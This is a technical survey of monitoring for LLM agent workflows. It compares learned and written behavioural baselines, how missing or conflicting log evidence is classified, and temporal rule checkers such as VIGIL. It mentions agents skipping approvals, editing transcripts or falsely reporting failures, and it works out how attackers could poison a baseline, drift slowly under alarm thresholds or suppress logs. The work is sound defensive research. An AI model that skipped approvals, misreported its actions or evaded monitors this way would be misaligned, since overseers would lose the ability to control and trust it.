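SentinelAgent is often grouped with monitors that learn their baseline from past runs, but its initial baseline comes from the configuration of the system it monitors. A language model reads that configuration, including agent roles and tool descriptions, and drafts a catalogue of normal and abnormal behaviour, which security experts then correct. He et al. considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a possible attack, but rejected this because it would raise too many false alarms. They evaluated the monitor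 only in the two case studies described above. They report that it detected the attacks, but give no detection or false-positive rates.

A third approach needs examples of attacks as well as normal runs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained classifiers on labelled sessions from agents, some of which use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. A second, ATBench, has about 500 of each, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks. The classifiers use numerical summaries of the text that agents send to tools and receive back, and they judge a session only after it has ended.

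The table gives results for TraceAegis with its strongest and weakest language models on the clinic task, and for XGBoost, one of Zavrak's best classifiers. XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

| Test | Model | Abnormal runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | about 3% (inferred) |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% | about 36% (inferred) |
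| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% | about 7% (inferred) |
| Purchasing | Gemma-3-27B | 71.3% | about 22% (inferred) |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | XGBoost | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| ATBench | XGBoost | 64.3% | 27.4% |

Liu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from their other figures. In the first row, the system detected 289 of 300 abnormal traces. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.967, which means about 10 false alarms. The reported accuracy of 0.965 fits a test with 300 normal traces, so the false-positive rate is about 10 in 300, or 3%. That may still be too high in practice, since most alerts will be false if attacks are rare.

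Learning the rules clearly helped the language models. DeepSeek-V3 detected 96.3% of the abnormal clinic traces with the rules and 77.7% without them. Detection also depended heavily on the splitting into units. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model, detection fell from 97.0% to 57.7% and more than half of the alarms were false.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that finds software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Testers planted hidden instructions that made the agent, for instance, write its report before checking its results. The system caught 132 of the 140 manipulated sequences. The researchers don't report how many ordinary runs it flagged, so their 94.3% "accuracy" is only a detection rate.

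These tests favour learning in one respect, because the clinic, purchasing and vulnerability agents all followed workflows that someone had designed. The designers could have written down the correct order of steps themselves. Learning saves more effort on the conditions, because few people would want to list every symptom for 18 departments. Whether order or content was harder to check depended on the task. In the purchasing task, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar malicious sequences with every model, but with DeepSeek-V3 it missed 20 of the 150 with a familiar order but the wrong content. In the clinic task, with the same model, it missed 9 unfamiliar sequences and only 2 with a familiar order.

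Zavrak's most useful result is that a classifier can do well in testing by recognising the task instead of the attack, because agents use different tools for different tasks. Zavrak measured this with AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier given only tool names, response lengths and a code computed from the inputs scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 on new tasks. Adding the text raised the score on new tasks to around 0.9, so Zavrak concludes that a detector must read the content.

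That conclusion probably does not apply to a skipped approval, which is visible in the list of steps the agent took. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed what the agent sent to its tools or got back from them, without changing which tools it chose.

Zavrak also acknowledges that a classifier could partly be recognising one language model's writing style, because all the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from glm-4-flash, while the normal ones came from eight models. The classifiers also need labelled attacks, which is an obstacle for a company that has had few. Zavrak tried training first on normal sessions alone and adding labels afterwards, but this gave no reliable advantage over using the labels from the start.

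### The 66.7% figure

In a review of earlier work, Zavrak cites a false-positive rate of 66.7% for a system trained on 35,000 synthetic traces. The figure comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026). It is based on only 15 normal traces, ten of which the system flagged as malicious, so it may not apply to learned baselines in general.

The system called 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious and the other five "suspicious", so it cleared none of them. With so few traces, a standard 95% interval for that false-alarm rate is wide, from about 38% to 88%. The system also called 9 of the 15 malicious traces malicious and the other six suspicious, so its middle category did not separate benign traces from malicious ones.

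Del Rosario fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters, although Zavrak's comparison table lists the system as using decision trees. By Del Rosario's estimate, about 90% of the training examples concerned attacks. The training data included few ordinary workflows, and the model flagged routine ones as data theft, for example when an agent queried a database, produced a PDF and emailed the report. Adding a statement to the prompt that most business workflows are harmless changed none of the summary results.

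The 66.7% figure is therefore evidence of what can happen when a detector trains on too little normal activity, but it is weak evidence against TraceAegis, which trains only on normal activity.

### Drift and poisoning

A learned baseline has to keep up with legitimate change. If the company switches to a new language model, its agents may use different tools or work at a different pace, and a fixed baseline will raise more false alarms. But if the baseline updates itself from recent runs, an attacker can gradually manipulate the data it learns from, as with classical anomaly detectors. Security researchers call this kind of manipulation poisoning.

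A single bad trace may be enough to corrupt the baseline that TraceAegis learns. Liu and colleagues designed it so that new traces can add relations between tools but never invalidate old ones. Suppose it learns the running example from a thousand correct runs and one in which the agent skipped the approval, and that approvals pass through the gateway like tool calls. The privileged call comes fifth in the correct runs but fourth in the bad one, which is the approval's usual position. Since the earliest position determines the level, the published algorithm would put the approval and the call on the same level and treat them as parallel steps. A later run that goes straight from risk assessment to the privileged call would then pass the order check.

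Liu and colleagues assume that the training traces are normal, so this results from breaking their assumption, not from an error in the method. But the assumption is hard to meet, since the Barista Agent skipped a step with no attacker involved. A company would have to check its past runs before learning from them, which requires some idea of the rules.

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) addresses poisoning more directly. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, wrote it as an individual proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it. It reports no experiments. The first version appeared in April 2026, and a revision issued on 26 August expires in February 2027.

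The April version adapts a method that companies already use to monitor their employees' accounts. For each agent, the monitor keeps statistics such as the number of events per minute, the variety of tools, the cost per task and how concentrated the agent's payments are among recipients. It then scores each new event from 0 to 1 by how unusual it is. In Sharif's example, an online shop's agent normally pays around $40, until an injected prompt makes it attempt repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient. The amount, the recipient and the burst of activity are all unusual for that agent.

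Against slower attacks, Sharif requires two baselines, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days. A large difference between them is itself a warning. The effect is easy to calculate for a steady change. Suppose an attacker diverts a growing share of an agent's payments, adding d percentage points a day. The 24-hour average lags half a day behind the current share and the 90-day average lags 45 days behind, so they differ by:

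45d − 0.5d = 44.5d

If the monitor raises an alarm at a difference of five points, the attacker can avoid it by adding 0.11 points a day, which comes to about 10 points in three months and 40 in a year. The long window slows the attacker considerably but does not stop a patient one.

Sharif's other defence is to compare each agent with a group of similar ones. This should expose an attacker who has changed the behaviour of a single agent. It would help much less if the whole group relied on the same compromised component, because all the agents would then drift together.

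The draft also requires a signed event whenever the company deploys new code or changes the model. An abrupt change in behaviour is suspicious without such an event but may be legitimate after one. The signed event serves a similar purpose to Brömme's recorded transition between policy versions. A single skipped approval would barely move any of Sharif's averages, so the draft also includes written detection rules for known sequences of events.

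A written rule does not change as the traffic changes, so the thousandth unapproved call violates it just as the first did. But people can still weaken it by adding exceptions. If a badly drafted rule produces a false alarm every day, its owner will be tempted to do this, and an attacker who can provoke such alarms might hope for that result. Brömme's procedure would record each exception and who authorised it, but would not prevent exceptions from being added.

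### Whether a monitor may change its own rules

Brömme forbids a monitor to modify its own detection policy in response to the events it observes. By contrast, SentinelAgent, the system described by He and colleagues, is meant to improve over time as its operators update its policy by adding newly discovered attack patterns, adjusting thresholds and refining the language model's prompts.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since both let people use findings to suggest better rules. In SentinelAgent, security analysts regularly review what the monitor found and missed, and their reviews inform the updates. Having the monitor learn its detection logic from traces automatically is only an idea for future work. The practical difference is that Brömme requires a separate authority, a new version and a retained copy of the old one, while SentinelAgent describes none of these. An auditor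 might therefore be unable to establish which policy SentinelAgent was applying on a given day.

This stems from a disagreement about what an attacker can reach. He and colleagues assume in their threat model that the monitor remains uncompromised, though they concede elsewhere that its language model is susceptible to hostile inputs. Brömme expects attackers to plant text for the monitor to read. If they succeed, a monitor that can change its own rules could grant a permanent exemption because of one misleading document. Brömme has the better argument here, because the monitor of an agent workflow has to handle material that outsiders wrote.

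A monitor that can't change its own rules is slower to adapt. If a new attack appears at two in the morning, the monitor will keep missing it until someone with the authority to update the rules is available. A company could shorten this delay by authorising in advance a narrow class of changes, such as ones that only add alerts and expire after a day. An attacker might still exploit these changes to flood analysts with false alarms.

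A learned baseline can flag behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit, and the company doesn't need to write a complete rulebook first. However, it treats whatever was common as acceptable, including bad habits and activity that an attacker introduced gradually. A written baseline lets an auditor find out who required a given approval and since when, but it covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

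For the approval in the running example, a written rule seems clearly preferable. The company knows what it requires, and the next run must comply regardless of how often past runs did. Learning the rules from past runs is more attractive for matters such as which department suits which symptom, where there are many rules and each one matters less.

A company can also use both, since a learned rule could enter the baseline as a proposal, the first of Brömme's five stages. TraceAegis produces rules that a person can read, such as the one that sends knee pain to orthopaedics, so an owner could check a batch and authorise it as a fixed version. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Brömme tested this arrangement. It would bring back some of the manual work that learning was supposed to save, because someone has to read the rules before authorising them.

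## Matching events to expectations when part of the view is missing

At 16:10 the privileged call appears in the gateway's log, but the monitor has no record of the approval that the baseline requires. The monitor first checks whether any record satisfies the rule. If none does, it checks whether a record of a real approval would have reached the monitor. Brömme keeps these checks separate. A monitor that combined them could not distinguish a logging failure from a skipped approval.

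### Matching one record to one rule

Brömme writes the comparison of an observation o with an expectation e, under policy version P_v, as a function with three possible results:

match(o, e) under P_v ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The result is true only if the observation meets every constraint in the rule, including the actor, the object, the timing and the source. It is false if the monitor has established an attribute that breaks a constraint, and unknown if the monitor can't establish an attribute that the result depends on.

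The approval rule evaluates to true when a signed record from the approval service contains the digest of this exact call. It evaluates to false for a genuine approval of a smaller change, because that approval's digest belongs to a different call. The sample record ae-0042 would give unknown, since it identifies the agent but doesn't clearly identify the call. An approval from an account that several analysts share would also give unknown, because the monitor can't determine whether the approver also requested the change.

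A false result is usually harmless. The approval of the smaller change belongs to another call, and the monitor goes on looking.

By default, an observation can satisfy only one mandatory expectation, so an agent can't use one approval for two calls. The monitor also has to remove duplicates. Version 1.4 of the company's policy requires two approvals, and if the network delivers the same approval twice, the monitor must count it only once.

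Brömme doesn't let a language model create a true match by itself, for example by reading "fine, go ahead" in a chat as an approval. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) supports this caution with experiments in which a language model read the records of multi-agent runs and judged whether a particular mechanism had broken. With a generic prompt, the model often drew conclusions that the records did not support. Prompts that set out what counts as evidence largely prevented this, but good results on one system did not carry over to another. Removing irrelevant records should not change a conclusion, and with one fixed prompt it changed none in 287 pairs of cases from Han's own benchmark. In a workflow that others had developed, the model kept its conclusion in only 13 of 28 pairs.

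### Whether the monitor could have seen the event

The second check gives the visibility of an expectation at time t, which Brömme writes as V_t(e). Visibility is Sufficient only if every required source was active, covered this part of the workflow, had capture switched on for this type of event, and has a known health status. The interval must also have no documented gap, and the monitor must have resolved identities and times within the policy's tolerance. Visibility is Insufficient if a known fault or omission means these conditions aren't met, and Unknown if the monitor can't establish whether they are met.

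A source can be healthy and still give Insufficient visibility. For example, an approval log might record only approvals of changes above a certain cost, so a missing record would not show that a cheaper change went unapproved.

Like source health, Sufficient visibility means only that there is no known problem. Gaps in the numbering of records can reveal a problem, and *HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic records of multi-agent systems, notes that a gap is detectable as soon as the next entry arrives. But if the most recent record is missing, no later entry exists to reveal the gap.

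In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) detect missing records by having each source regularly send a short message with the current time and its highest record number. If the approval service's message at 16:10 gives 42 as the highest number and the monitor holds only 41 records, one is missing. If no message arrives before a timeout on the monitor's own clock, the monitor marks the source as unavailable.

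They tested the new design on a surveillance swarm of four vehicles whose missions are planned by a language model. One rule allowed entry to a sensitive zone only after authorisation, which has the same form as requiring approval before a call. They counted false all-clears, in which a monitor reported compliance on evidence that appeared complete, although a violation had occurred. Across nine incidents, separate monitors on each vehicle gave nine false all-clears, a central monitor that could not report missing evidence gave three, and the new design gave none. In another test, leaving out the short messages reduced the data sent by less than 7% and produced false all-clears at 25 of 72 time steps.

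A monitor also needs a record when an agent leaves a run, because a silent agent may have finished its work or been cut off by an attacker. When Kekatos and colleagues had the monitor treat silent vehicles as departed, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it treated them as still present, it left 27 results undecided even though a departure had already settled them. Sending departure records along the same protected path as other evidence removed both problems.

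The swarm was small, and the researchers simulated part of the communication. The assumption that sources never forge or alter their own events is a more serious limit for agent workflows. It may be reasonable for an approval service or a tool gateway, but not for an agent's own log, given the attempts to edit transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

### The four states

Brömme combines the two checks into one state for each expectation that is due. The last column applies each case to the approval.

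| Evidence | Visibility | State | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True match, no unresolved conflict | Sufficient | Observed | The service holds a signed approval of this call |
| True match under a rule for settling conflicts | Sufficient | Observed, with a separate Evidence Conflict finding | The agent denies that an approval exists, but the policy gives priority to the service |
| No true match | Sufficient | Unobserved | The log was working and contains no approval |
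| No true match | Insufficient or Unknown | Unknown | The log was down from 15:50 to 16:00 |
| Resolved contrary condition | Sufficient | Violated | The analyst refused the request |
| Unknown match | Any | Unknown | The approval doesn't identify the call |
| Unresolved conflict between sources | Any | Unknown, with a separate Evidence Conflict finding | Two approval databases disagree and no rule settles it |

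Here, "unknown" can describe a match, visibility or the final state, so a monitor's reports need to show which of these is unknown.

"Unobserved" is the easiest state to misread. It means that the monitor checked the right place, with no known fault, and found no record of the expected event. Someone may still have given approval by telephone, or the record may have been lost without anyone noticing. "Violated" requires a record that contradicts the rule, such as a logged refusal.

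### How this differs from standard runtime verification

Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a running program against a formal rule, has long used three values. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines a rule as true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

One of their examples is a program that must not start a new thread (a parallel line of execution) before it has finished initialising. The approval rule has the same form and reads "no call until approval":

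¬call U approval

Their method turns such a rule into a small state machine. For the approval rule, the machine starts as inconclusive, then moves permanently to true if an approval comes first or to false if a call comes first. Some rules, such as "someone eventually verifies every change", remain inconclusive however long the monitor waits, because the verification could still come. The deadline in an expectation avoids this by setting a time after which the monitor can assess the rule.

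For Bauer and colleagues, a verdict is inconclusive when it depends on events that have not happened yet. Brömme's Unknown also covers events that may already have happened without the monitor seeing them. The standard state machine treats the trace as complete up to the present. If the log lost the approval, the machine returns false as soon as the call appears and never corrects itself. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) also identifies the opposite error, where a monitor treats an incomplete trace as complete and misses a real violation.

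Researchers worked on this problem well before AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats a log as a structure in which each fact is true, false or unknown. An ordinary trace is a special case that is complete up to some moment. The paper's algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a "residual policy" to check when more information arrives. In the running example, the residual policy would require an approval of this call, given before 16:10, so an investigator would know what to look for.

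Conformance checking, part of process mining, compares logs of business processes with a model of how they should run. It closely resembles workflow monitoring, but Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, noted that checking compliance still required a complete trace. They proposed distinguishing strong compliance from conditional compliance, which allows for events missing from the log. The run at 16:10 is conditionally compliant, because it complies only if an unrecorded approval took place between the risk assessment and the call.

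A monitor needs an answer like Unknown. Kekatos and colleagues prove that if an attacker can suppress evidence, no monitor can always answer by a deadline, always give a definite answer and never be wrong. Their proof concerns incidents established by combining events from several sources, but the same reasoning applies to the approval. Suppose that in one run the analyst approves and an attacker blocks the record, while in another the analyst never approves. The monitor has the same records in both runs, so any definite answer it gives at 16:10 is wrong in one of them.

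### The due-event match ratio

Brömme also defines a single number for a whole run:

C_t = M_t / |D_t|

D_t is the set of mandatory expectations due at time t, and M_t is the number of those expectations that are Observed. If nothing is due yet, the ratio does not apply.

At 16:10, suppose four expectations are due: the policy check, the risk assessment, the approval, and the appearance of the call in the gateway's log. All but the approval are Observed, so C_t = 3/4 = 0.75. The ratio is the same in three very different situations:

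- **Unobserved:** the log was working and contains no approval, so someone should ask the analyst.
- **Unknown:** the log was down, so someone should look for the approval elsewhere and find out why the log failed.
- **Violated:** the analyst refused and the agent made the call anyway, which needs attention at once.

A dashboard that showed only 0.75 would hide this difference, so Brömme requires the monitor to report the states separately. The ratio also gives every expectation the same weight, so a run with 99 routine steps and one skipped approval would score 0.99.

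Verification, the sixth step of the workflow, is not counted yet. If the policy allows 30 minutes for it, it becomes due at 16:40. Counting it at 16:10 would lower the ratio to 3/5, or 0.60, and penalise the run for a step that was not yet due. If an agent verifies the change on time, the ratio rises to 4/5, or 0.80, at 16:40, although the approval is still missing.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* defines an earlier version of the ratio as the number of expected events with a validated observation divided by the number of all expected events, whether or not they are due. The paper treats any value below 1 as a gap in capture. This is too narrow, because an approval that never took place lowers the ratio just as a lost record does.

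Both papers take the list of expected events from the policy, and the earlier one explains why. If the monitor built the list from the log, an approval missing from the log would also be missing from the list, and the run with the problem would get a perfect ratio of 3/3.

The later definition only partly solves this problem. An expectation becomes due when its trigger occurs, and the monitor detects the trigger from the same kind of records it uses to detect other events. If an agent bypasses the gateway with a leaked credential, the monitor receives no record of a request for a privileged call, so the approval never becomes due. The company can reduce this risk by adding a second trigger from outside the gateway, such as a change in the cloud provider's records.

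### What a missing record proves

This example uses invented figures to show how much the monitor's accuracy depends on the quality of the log. Suppose agents skip the approval once in every 1,000 runs, and the log captures 99% of the approvals that analysts give. In 100,000 runs, agents skip 100 approvals and analysts give 99,900, of which the log loses 1%, or 999. The monitor therefore finds no record of approval in 1,099 runs, but the agent skipped the approval in only 100 of them, about 9%.

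In general, if s is the share of runs with a skipped approval and c is the share of real approvals that the log captures:

P(skipped, given no record) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

| Real approvals captured | Records lost in 100,000 runs | Chance that a missing record means a skipped approval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,990 | 1% |
| 99% | 999 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | 50% |
| 99.99% | about 10 | 91% |

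A missing approval record is strong evidence that an agent skipped the approval only if the log loses such records much less often than agents skip approvals. If agents rarely skip approvals, the log must lose records even more rarely, which is hard to achieve.

Separating visibility from matching makes the evidence more useful. Suppose a log captures 99% of records, and most of the losses come from known outages, which affect 0.9% of runs and lose every record. At other times the log loses 0.1% of records. If a record is missing outside an outage, the approval is Unobserved and there is a 50% chance that it was skipped. During an outage, the state is Unknown and the chance is 0.1%, the same as the base rate of skipped approvals. A monitor that ignored outages would estimate about 9% in both cases.

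The calculation assumes that the company knows both rates, that every run needed an approval, that a skipped approval never leaves a forged record, and that the log loses records at random. An attacker can violate the last assumption by skipping the approval and disabling the log at the same time, so a monitor should not treat Unknown as reassuring. Brömme would have the monitor report gaps in the evidence path as separate findings.

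The rate of skipping also varies between runs. If agents skip the approval in one of every ten runs that include a document with suspected injected instructions, and the log captures 99% of approvals, then about 92% of the missing records in those runs are due to skipped approvals. Brömme's states are not probabilities, and few companies will have good estimates of these rates. This calculation is mainly useful for deciding whether a better log is worth paying for.

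Another approach is to estimate what the missing records contained. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) uses statistical models of a program's usual behaviour to fill the gaps left when a system switches off its monitor to save computing time. This makes sense when the gaps are unrelated to misconduct. In the running example, however, a model trained on past runs would almost always fill in an approval, even in runs where an attacker had prevented one.

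### When sources disagree

Brömme gives a case in which an agent reports that its privileged call failed, but the gateway logged sending the call and the external system recorded receiving it. If the policy accepts these two records together as sufficient evidence, the call is Observed. The monitor issues a separate Evidence Conflict finding to keep the agent's contradictory report on record. If no rule settles such disagreements, the expectation remains Unknown.

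Accepting the version that most records support would be a poor substitute for such a rule, because two records from one server may share the same fault and outnumber a correct receipt from an outside system.

The three records may not contradict each other. The gateway and the recipient confirm that the call arrived, but the agent's report is about whether it succeeded, and the cloud provider may have received the request and then rejected it. The expectation therefore has to specify whether the call must be sent, received or completed. A sent call may be enough for a rule about unauthorised attempts, but the verification step must establish whether the settings changed.

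The conflict deserves attention even when the call itself is Observed. If the reply was lost, the agent may mistakenly treat the call as failed and make the change again. It may also be reporting a false failure to hide the change. The monitor can report the conflict without choosing between these explanations.

Han's method is stricter and declares the measurement invalid, with no verdict on the mechanism, when records contradict each other or belong to the wrong source. This avoids drawing conclusions from bad data, but it would let an agent prevent any verdict by filing a false report. Brömme's ranking, which is fixed in advance, seems better where agents may be hostile, as long as the agent's own report can't outrank the gateway.

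### Late records, clocks and parallel branches

A record can arrive long after its event. Suppose the approval service uploads its records at 15:50 and again at 16:20. The analyst approves the change at 15:55. The agent makes the call at 16:10, and the monitor finds no approval. The record arrives at 16:20, and the state changes to Observed. Brömme allows this correction but keeps the earlier state in the history, so an auditor can see what information the monitor had at each moment. Reversing the change would not erase a deviation either, because a reversal can satisfy only a separate rule about reversals.

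If the monitor had marked the approval Unobserved at 16:10, it would have raised a false alarm that was predictable from its own upload schedule. Kekatos and colleagues avoid this by attaching each result to the latest time up to which every relevant source has confirmed that its records are complete. At 16:10, the records are confirmed complete only up to 15:50, so the monitor can't yet judge the approval. This delays results, and an attacker who blocks one source can extend the delay indefinitely. For a high-impact call, the monitor should probably report Unknown immediately and correct it later.

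Events may also reach the monitor out of order. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which presents a monitoring framework for agents, orders a trace by when events were delivered and does not model clock synchronisation. In the example above, such a trace would show the call before the approval, although the approval came first. Brömme therefore distinguishes when an event occurs from when the monitor processes it.

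Event times come from clocks that may be out of sync. If the approval is timestamped 16:09:59, the call is timestamped 16:10:00 and the policy allows for two seconds of error, the monitor can't determine which came first, so the match is unknown. A digest can establish the order without the clocks. If the gateway's record of the call contains the digest of the signed approval, the approval must have existed before that record.

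Some steps have no required order. The company might let the policy check and the risk assessment run in parallel, provided both finish before the request for approval. Brömme keeps such branches separate until an explicit joining point, so a delay in one doesn't count against the other. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a formal version, in which the monitor returns the same verdict for every ordering of independent actions. In the worst case, the size of these monitors grows faster than any fixed number of stacked exponentials. Workflows usually allow the joining points to be stated by hand, which takes much less computation.

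### Cases the model leaves open

Brömme's table of states has no row for a true match when visibility is poor. The accompanying text defines an expectation as Observed whenever a validated true match exists, and as Unknown whenever visibility remains unresolved. If the monitor receives a signed approval of the exact call from a log whose health it can't establish, the expectation fits both definitions.

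In the design by Kekatos and colleagues, missing evidence weakens a claim that an event did not happen but not a claim that it did, because losing other records doesn't make a genuine record false. The approval should therefore normally be marked Observed, with a note that visibility was poor. Rules that also depend on the absence of an event need different treatment. If the policy requires exactly one approval, or allows the analyst to withdraw it, the faulty log may have lost a second approval or a withdrawal, so the state should be Unknown.

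The table also has no row for a contrary condition under poor visibility. If the analyst refused the request at 15:50 and the log then failed, the refusal is still good evidence. But the analyst may have changed their mind at 15:58, while the log was down, so Violated is safe only if the policy makes a refusal final.

The rule that a call may not run before its approval is harder to check. In the running example, Brömme marks the missing approval Unobserved and adds that the sequence is Violated if the call "also violates a required ordering rule", but the paper doesn't explain what would establish that violation. If the approval service recorded the approval at 16:15, the monitor has direct evidence that it came after the call. If there is no approval record, the monitor can mark the sequence Violated only by concluding that no approval took place, and one of the model's design principles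 forbids inferring this from an Unobserved event.

Han's method considers every complete run that could have produced the available records and declares a violation only if all of them break the rule. In one such run, the approval came at 15:55, in the correct order, and its record was lost without a trace, so the method would not declare a violation here. Han also shows that if removing records changes a definite verdict, it should change it to unknown. The ordering rule doesn't meet this requirement, because a silent fault that deleted the approval record from a compliant run would change the verdict from satisfied to Violated.

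The simplest fix is to make the ordering rule depend on the approval's state. When the approval is Unobserved or Unknown, the order is also Unknown, and the monitor reports one missing approval without adding an ordering violation.

The company could also rewrite the rule to cover something the monitor can see. The new rule might forbid the gateway from releasing a privileged call unless the request includes the digest of a signed approval. If the gateway's log shows a release with the digest field empty, that record contradicts the rule, and Violated is justified whatever the analyst did. The new rule is stricter, because an analyst who approves an urgent change by telephone would now cause a violation every time.

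## Checking order and data flow across a whole run

A gateway can enforce the digest rule by examining one request, because the request has to contain evidence of the approval, but most tool calls contain no evidence of earlier steps. Suppose two runs end in the same privileged call with the same parameters, but the analyst approved the change in only one of them. A filter that receives only the call gets identical input in both runs, so it either allows both calls or blocks both, and is wrong about one. More detailed rules for single calls would not help, because the runs differ only in their earlier events.

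*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a failure in an online shop's agent, which had to identify each customer before doing anything else. When a customer gave an order number and asked to return a camera, the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer, even though a second language model was checking its output against the written policy. Looking up orders is part of the agent's job, so the lookup was wrong only because the agent hadn't identified the customer first.

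Checking only the final result has a similar weakness. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares two runs of an agent that answers questions about a program's code. In one run the agent searches and reads the files, and in the other it gives the same answer without opening any. Both runs pass a test of the answer, but the agent in the second run would be wrong if the code had changed since its model learned about it.

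### Rules about order

Three kinds of rule cover many of these requirements. A precedence rule allows one event only after another, such as a call that requires prior approval. A response rule requires a later event whenever an earlier one occurs, such as a verification after every change. An absence rule forbids an event altogether, such as a transfer to an unapproved account.

In the running example, the precedence rule is:

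□(call(x) ⇒ ◇⁻ approval(x))

The box means "at every point in the run", and the diamond with a minus sign means "at some earlier point". The formula therefore means "whenever the agent makes call x, someone has already approved x". Both instances of x stand for the digest of the exact call, so an approval of a smaller change does not count.

This rule is stricter than "no call until approval", which allows any number of unapproved calls after the first approval. The stricter rule still lets one approval cover two identical calls, which Brömme's one-to-one matching prevents.

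Matching values also matters in the shop. Kamath and colleagues' rule requires that the identification succeeded and that the identified customer owns the order. Without the second condition, an attacker could identify themselves truthfully and then ask about someone else's order.

A monitor can report a broken precedence or absence rule as soon as the agent proposes the offending call. An open-ended response rule stays inconclusive during the run, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run has ended. A limit such as "within the next ten events" lets the monitor check the rule sooner.

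### How VIGIL checks a run

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks these rules against all the tool calls in a run. The monitor is designed for agent "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools with written conditions of use.

The main example is a recorded run in which an agent processed video from a camera in a moving car. The agent had to produce masks, which mark the moving objects in each frame. Everything in the video appears to move because the car does, so the agent first estimated the camera's motion and then compensated for it.

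Each call was acceptable by itself, but the policy required the agent to validate this motion estimate before any later step used it, and the agent did not. It checked the final mask only for the correct format, and the mask passed. If the estimate was wrong, the mask could show a pedestrian as part of the background, and the car's planning software would not avoid them.

VIGIL handles the run in four steps:

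1. **Convert the calls into typed events.** An agent can read a file with a shell command or a dedicated tool, and VIGIL records both as the same type of event. Each event has an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened record of the output. Here, one event has the motion estimate M as its output, and a later event, which aligns the video frames, has M as an input.
2. **Compile the specification into rules.** A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the written conditions into a small formal language. It may use only actions, argument names and values that appear in the run, and ordinary code rejects any rule that breaks this restriction. The model doesn't judge the run.
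3. **Test each rule.** VIGIL gives the facts of the run and one rule to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The rule requires an earlier validation of M, and the facts contain none. They contradict each other, so the run breaks the rule.
4. **Name the call.** The solver returns a minimal set of conditions that produces the contradiction. Each condition belongs to one event, in this case the alignment step that used M.

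VIGIL can run these steps before a call takes effect and block the call if it breaks a rule. The company then decides whether to stop the run, ask a person or let the agent try again.

Stopping the run is often a poor choice. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models under similar rules. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent tried again, improved compliance for five of them. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations. For four models, this did worse than either the warnings or no enforcement, because the agent had no chance to recover.

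VIGIL's language covers order and matching values but cannot add up amounts, so it could not express the purchasing agent's $250 daily limit.

Li and colleagues also assume that the trace contains everything the run did, so VIGIL treats a missing record as proof that the event did not happen. It has no equivalent of Unobserved or Unknown. VIGIL would therefore block a permitted call if its approval were missing from the log, and would report that a run had complied if the record of a forbidden transfer were missing. The assumption is more reasonable for tool calls that VIGIL's own collector records in a sandbox than for approvals given in another system.

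### The main test

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs from two collections of agent tasks, SkillsBench and Skill-Inject. The agent had violated a skill's specification in 72 of these runs. They compared VIGIL with two systems that check each action as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that read the whole run.

The first system, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), uses rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent proposes a bank transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The second, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The language-model judge was Claude Opus 4.6.

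| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Recall | False alarms (of 80 benign runs) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 95.8% | 8 | 89.6% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 47.2% | 12 | 73.9% |
| Progent | 40 | 55.6% | 47 | 46.0% |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 66.7% | 5 | 90.6% |

Recall is the share of violating runs that a system caught. VIGIL caught far more violations than the others, although the judge raised slightly fewer false alarms. Almost half of the test runs broke a rule, so VIGIL's precision would be lower where violations are rare.

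The choice of runs probably favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues discarded runs if the trace lacked the evidence to judge them or the specification was ambiguous, and they counted a run as violating only if they could identify the events responsible. These rules make the labels more reliable but remove the cases hardest for a monitor that works from traces.

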